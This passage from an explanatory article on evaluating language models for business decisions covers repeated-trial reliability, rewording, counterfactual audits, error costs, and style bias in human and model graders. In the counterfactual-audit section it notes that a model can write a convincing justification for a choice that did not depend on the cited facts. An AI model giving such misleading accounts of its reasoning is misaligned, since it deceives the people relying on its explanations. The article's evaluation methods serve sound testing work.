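| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |

Small differences between models on a single try become large over 16 tries. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by less than 7 points on a single try and by 29 points over 16.

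On average, about half of the shortfall in the second column came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. The company can find the occasional errors by running a case again and comparing the answers, but it needs an answer key to find the errors that occur every time. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were of this latter kind. It got 97.8% of questions right on a single try, and its chance of getting the same question right four times was 97.5%.

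A model's settings also affect its reliability. When Kelly and colleagues reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort to low, its score on a single try fell by only 3 points, but its score for all 16 answers fell by 18 points, to 74.3%. A company that tests a model at high effort but runs it at low effort to save money has not tested the configuration it uses.

These figures would be too pessimistic for everyday questions, because the test includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models failed. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which matters for charts and scanned invoices but less for a text file of delivery records. On groups of questions without pictures, the nine best models got all 16 answers right 83% to 97% of the time. People got 91% of the original questions right, but the second column has no human equivalent because each person answered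 a question only once and didn't see the three variants.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer service and research tasks, and found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability may be improving faster in newer models. In Kelly and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5.2 got all 16 answers right in 73.7% of groups, compared with 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. But the two studies used very different tasks, and it is easier to be consistent when answering a simple question than when handling a long conversation with a customer.

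### Rewording the case

A model that picks the right supplier may pick the wrong one when someone words the same request differently. Rabanser and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each task and divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals. Many models were sensitive to the wording, even though they performed well when the researchers made the models' tools fail or changed the data format.

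That ratio can hide instability. If rewording turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same and the ratio is 1. A company should compare the choices before and after rewording case by case.

Several versions are better than one. Among the 12 best models on *Humanity's First Exam*, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. Someone who had happened to test one of the other three would have seen a perfect record. (Kelly and colleagues changed names, order and details, and sometimes the right answer, so their variants go further than paraphrases.)

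### The counterfactual audit

A company that has tested whether a model's choices stay the same under rewording also needs to test whether they change when the relevant facts do. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a test, called a counterfactual audit, for simulations in which language models play the people of an artificial society. The researcher changes one input, for example by inverting a price incentive, and checks over several parallel runs whether the model's decisions move in the direction that theory predicts. The test is needed because a model can write a convincing justification for a choice that didn't depend on the facts cited in the justification.

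The manager's case works well for an audit because the best answer is easy to recalculate.

| Change to the case | Northgate, per delivery | Halden, per delivery | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,020 | $1,000 | Halden |
| A late delivery costs $1,000 instead of $2,000 | $960 | $980 | Northgate |
| The suppliers swap delivery records | $940 | $1,080 | Northgate |
| Halden's logo is green instead of blue | $1,020 | $1,000 | Halden |
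| Halden's offer comes first in the file | $1,020 | $1,000 | Halden |

A model that always recommends Halden passes the last two tests and fails the second and third. A model that reacts to every change does the opposite. The irrelevant fact needs to be chosen carefully, because a detail such as the year Halden opened could be evidence of how stable it is.

Each version of the prompt needs several runs. If a model picks Halden 80% of the time whatever the prompt contains, two single runs will give different answers 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A tester who ran each version once could easily mistake the difference for an effect of the logo. Comparing shares is safer, such as nine recommendations of Halden in ten runs before the change and two in ten after it.

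The audit also tests the memo's explanation. If the cost of a stopped line is decisive according to the memo, but the model still picks Halden when that cost falls to $1,000, the manager shouldn't assume the model chose Halden for the reason given. Weaker models often failed similar tests with irrelevant pictures and altered customer records.

### What an error costs

Suppose a company tests two models on 200 past decisions. Model A answers all of them and gets 170 right. Model B answers 140, gets 135 right and refers the other 60 to a person. If a referral earns nothing, like any other abstention, the scores at an error penalty of L are

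A: 170 − 30L

B: 135 − 5L

| Error penalty L | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 135 |
| 1 | 140 | 130 |
| 1.4 | 128 | 128 |
| 9 | −100 | 90 |

The ranking changes at a penalty of 1.4. If an error costs about as much as a right answer earns, as it might when the model sorts routine enquiries, the company should prefer Model A. If an error costs nine times as much, Model A does more harm than good, and referring everything to a person would be better. The best choice therefore depends on the penalty, which varies with the company's business.

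Scoring a referral as zero leaves out the staff time it takes and the value of the decision that staff then make. If each referral costs a quarter of what a right answer earns, Model B loses 15 points and the ranking changes at a penalty of 2 instead of 1.4. If staff decide 54 of the 60 referred cases correctly, Model B and the staff together have 189 right answers and 11 wrong ones, which beats Model A at any penalty, before staff costs. The cases that a model refers may be the hard ones, so the company should measure how well its staff decide them.

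Model B's low error rate is also uncertain. With only 5 errors in 140 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 8%. At 8%, Model B would make about 11 mistakes and score about 30 points with a penalty of 9 per mistake. It would still be far ahead of Model A, but comparing models with closer scores would require more cases.

A single penalty treats all errors alike, even though a wrong order can lose $20 or stop a factory. Where the company can calculate the regret of each choice, it can add up the money lost instead of counting mistakes. Rare disasters need to be reported separately. Rabanser and colleagues grade rule violations by severity and leave them out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. In customer service, the most common violation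 was a wrong charge or refund.

They also point out that an agent must be more reliable if it acts alone than if a person checks its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to that person, but not an acceptable replacement.

### Separating style from substance in grades

The writing comes last because graders find it hard to ignore. A company can measure how much the writing affects their ratings with a crossed design. For each case, it prepares four memos, one for each combination of right or wrong recommendation and polished or plain writing. The polished and plain versions of each recommendation contain the same facts and arguments. Each grader sees only one memo per case, chosen at random, and rates its quality from 1 to 5. Suppose the average ratings are as follows (the numbers are invented):

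| | Polished | Plain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Wrong recommendation | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Average | 4.35 | 3.45 | |

Polish adds 0.9 points on average and a right recommendation adds 0.4, so the graders reward style more than twice as much as correctness. Polish also helps wrong memos more (1.0) than right ones (0.8), so the difference between their scores shrinks from 0.5 points in plain memos to 0.3 in polished ones, the kind current models write.

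With these graders, a model that wrote polished memos and was always wrong would average 4.2, while a model that wrote plainly and was always right would average 3.7. An ordinary comparison of the two would favor the first model without showing that style was the reason. The crossed design shows this because it varies style and correctness independently.

### Evidence that people reward style

The most widely used rankings of chatbots rely on people's preferences. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated how much of a model's score came from the length and formatting of its answers. The ranking normally gives each model a strength β such that the chance of model A beating model B depends on the difference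 between their strengths. They added a term for style:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and γ is the weight that voters give it. An extra 20 tokens therefore has almost no effect when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long (z = 0.02), but a large one when they are 40 and 20 (z = 0.33). If γ were 1, an answer of 300 tokens would beat one of 100 tokens from an equally strong model 62% of the time. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

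Length mattered most, and removing the effect of style changed the ranking. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. But the correction may remove too much. Some answers are longer because they work through the problem, and voters may have had good reason to prefer them. The three researchers acknowledge this and suggest randomised trials in which the same content would appear in different lengths and formats (a crossed design).

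Style corrections have since become common. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that corrects for length, formatting and loading time. The right correction depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently when models answered with web search, so in August 2025 Arena stopped applying the correction to that ranking by default. It now publishes its rankings for text, images, search and documents with and without the correction.

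None of these corrections checks whether an answer is true. If a right and a wrong answer have the same length and layout, the corrections change nothing, and the result depends on whether the voter spots the error, which people do unreliably. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people's overall preferences gave too little weight to factual errors and that an assertive tone distorted their judgement of errors. People also preferred more assertive answers.

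### Evidence that model graders reward style

Human graders are slow and expensive, so many companies have a second language model grade the first. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this practice with 600 research ideas from published papers. A model rewrote each idea in 15 versions. Some changed only the style, for example by adding grand claims, while others changed the substance by removing the support for an idea or adding a logical flaw. People checked a sample of the style-only versions and found that more than 90% kept the original content.

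The hardest test compared a strong idea in plain words with a weak idea presented persuasively. On average, four general-purpose models gave the strong idea the higher score only 55% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the 50% expected from a coin toss. Results also varied so widely between models that a company has to test the one it uses as a grader. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored the strong idea higher 94% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so only 1% of the time.

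Telling the graders to consider the influence of style raised the average only to 57%, and it lowered the result for Qwen3.5-4B. When a separately trained program identified each text's style and passed this to the grader, the average was 90%. All the graders were small or open models, so a leading commercial model might do better without such help.

In one setting, the scores from one of the graders, a model specialised in reviewing research, seemed almost unaffected by style. But it gave nearly everything the same score, so it never scored the better idea above the worse one. A test of a grader therefore has to include pairs that differ in substance as well as pairs that differ in style.

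Style can also affect which entries make a shortlist. When Ji and colleagues rewrote the ideas in a different style, about 16% of the top 30 changed. A purchasing manager who uses a model to cut 600 offers to 30 would face the same problem if some suppliers wrote more persuasively than others.

Giving the grader the correct solution helps but may not be enough. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o was given the official criteria and the correct analysis to grade other models' answers in a Polish legal exam. It gave higher marks than the human examiners. It and the examiners roughly agreed about style and language, and disagreed mainly about the legal substance.

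Some model graders are largely unaffected by style. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a scoring system based on a language model and found that padding an answer with meaningless text didn't raise its score, and that simple words and sentences scored about as well as sophisticated ones. Earlier studies had found that spelling errors strongly influenced human graders, so a well-designed model grader can be fairer than a person. Comparing a short answer with a key is also much easier than judging a memo. Kelly and colleagues used a model to make this comparison, and a second model from another company flagged as doubtful only 3% of the answers that the first had marked wrong.

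### The fluency fallacy index

Taillandier and colleagues propose a single number for how badly graders do at this. By the "fluency fallacy", they mean that people fail to tell valid decisions from invalid ones when a fluent justification comes with both. Graders rate how plausible each decision looks, and a program checks separately whether it is valid, for example whether the agent could afford what it bought. The index is

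1 − AUC

where the AUC is again the chance that a valid decision gets a higher rating than an invalid one. The index is 0 if the graders always rate valid decisions higher and 0.5 if their ratings are no better than chance. Above 0.5, the ratings are misleading, because invalid decisions tend to look more plausible than valid ones.

Taillandier and colleagues haven't calculated the index for any real graders. The experiment in which people judged chatbots' explanations found an AUC of about 0.59, which gives a rough estimate of 0.41 for the index.

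The index may be high because the decisions are hard to judge, rather than because the prose is fluent. To find out, a company can have one group of graders judge the decisions with the written justifications and another group judge them from only the record of orders, prices and stock. If the index is 0.4 with the justifications and 0.2 without them, the justifications are making graders miss errors they could otherwise have found. Taillandier and colleagues recommend judging simulated agents from such records.

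The index also depends on the mix of memos graded. In the crossed example, suppose there are equal numbers of all four kinds of memo and each gets exactly its group's average rating. A wrong memo would then outscore a right one only when the wrong one is polished and the right one plain. That is one of the four possible pairings, so the index would be 0.25. If all the right memos were plain and all the wrong ones polished, the index would be 1, even with the same graders and standards. Two companies can therefore compare their indices only if they used a similar mix of memos.

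### Decisions without a known best answer

Nobody can write down the best answer to whether a company should enter a new market, but parts of the test still work. A checker can verify the facts in the memo, and repeated runs show whether the recommendation is stable. The counterfactual audit only requires knowing which way a change in the facts should move the recommendation. For example, a higher import tariff on the company's product shouldn't make the model more favourable to entry. The tester can also add a dominated option, such as the same plan at a higher cost, which the model should never choose.

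To test the recommendation itself, several experts can decide the case independently before they see the model's text. If they split evenly, the company can't use the case to tell a good model from a bad one. If they disagree about goals, such as growth versus safety, the company has to set its priorities before the test or accept that it is measuring the model's preferences.

### Luck

Outcomes are an unreliable measure of decision quality because they also depend on chance. At a late rate of 6%, Northgate has a 54% chance of making ten deliveries without a delay. If no delivery was late, a manager who chose Northgate for a trial order of ten would have saved $600 compared with Halden's price, and would probably conclude that the model's warning was wrong. Even over all 500 deliveries, Northgate would turn out cheaper about one time in five if delays are independent.

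A fair score therefore uses what the model could have known at the time. Calculating expected costs does this, but the calculation is only as accurate as the late rates it uses. Results matter more when a company has hundreds of similar decisions, because luck then mostly averages out and the results can show that the assumed late rates were wrong.

### Leaked and overused tests

A model may have seen the test questions during training, so Kelly and colleagues publish only 112 of their 544. A company that tests a model on its own past decisions mostly avoids this problem, unless the outcomes were in the news. It can also change the names and numbers and recalculate the answers, or use decisions made after the model's knowledge cutoff.

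Even on a private test, a score can be too high if a company tries several versions and keeps only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies had privately tested models on Chatbot Arena and reported only selected scores. If ten equally good versions each get a score with a random error of about 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. The same error occurs when a company tries ten prompts on the same 50 cases and keeps the one that scores highest. It should set some cases aside and use them once, after it has chosen the prompt.

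### When the explanation is part of the job

Sometimes the company is paying for clear writing. A bank may have to explain to a customer why it refused a loan, and a board can't approve a plan it doesn't understand. In these cases the right choice with an unreadable explanation is a failure, so the writing deserves its own score.

That score should measure what readers can do with the text instead of how good it looks. After reading the memo, a manager should be able to name the recommended supplier, give the main reason and say what would change the decision. The tester can also plant an error in some copies, such as a late-delivery rate of 2% for Northgate, and give readers the delivery records. If more readers find the error in one version than in another, that version is the better explanation, even if readers liked the other one more.
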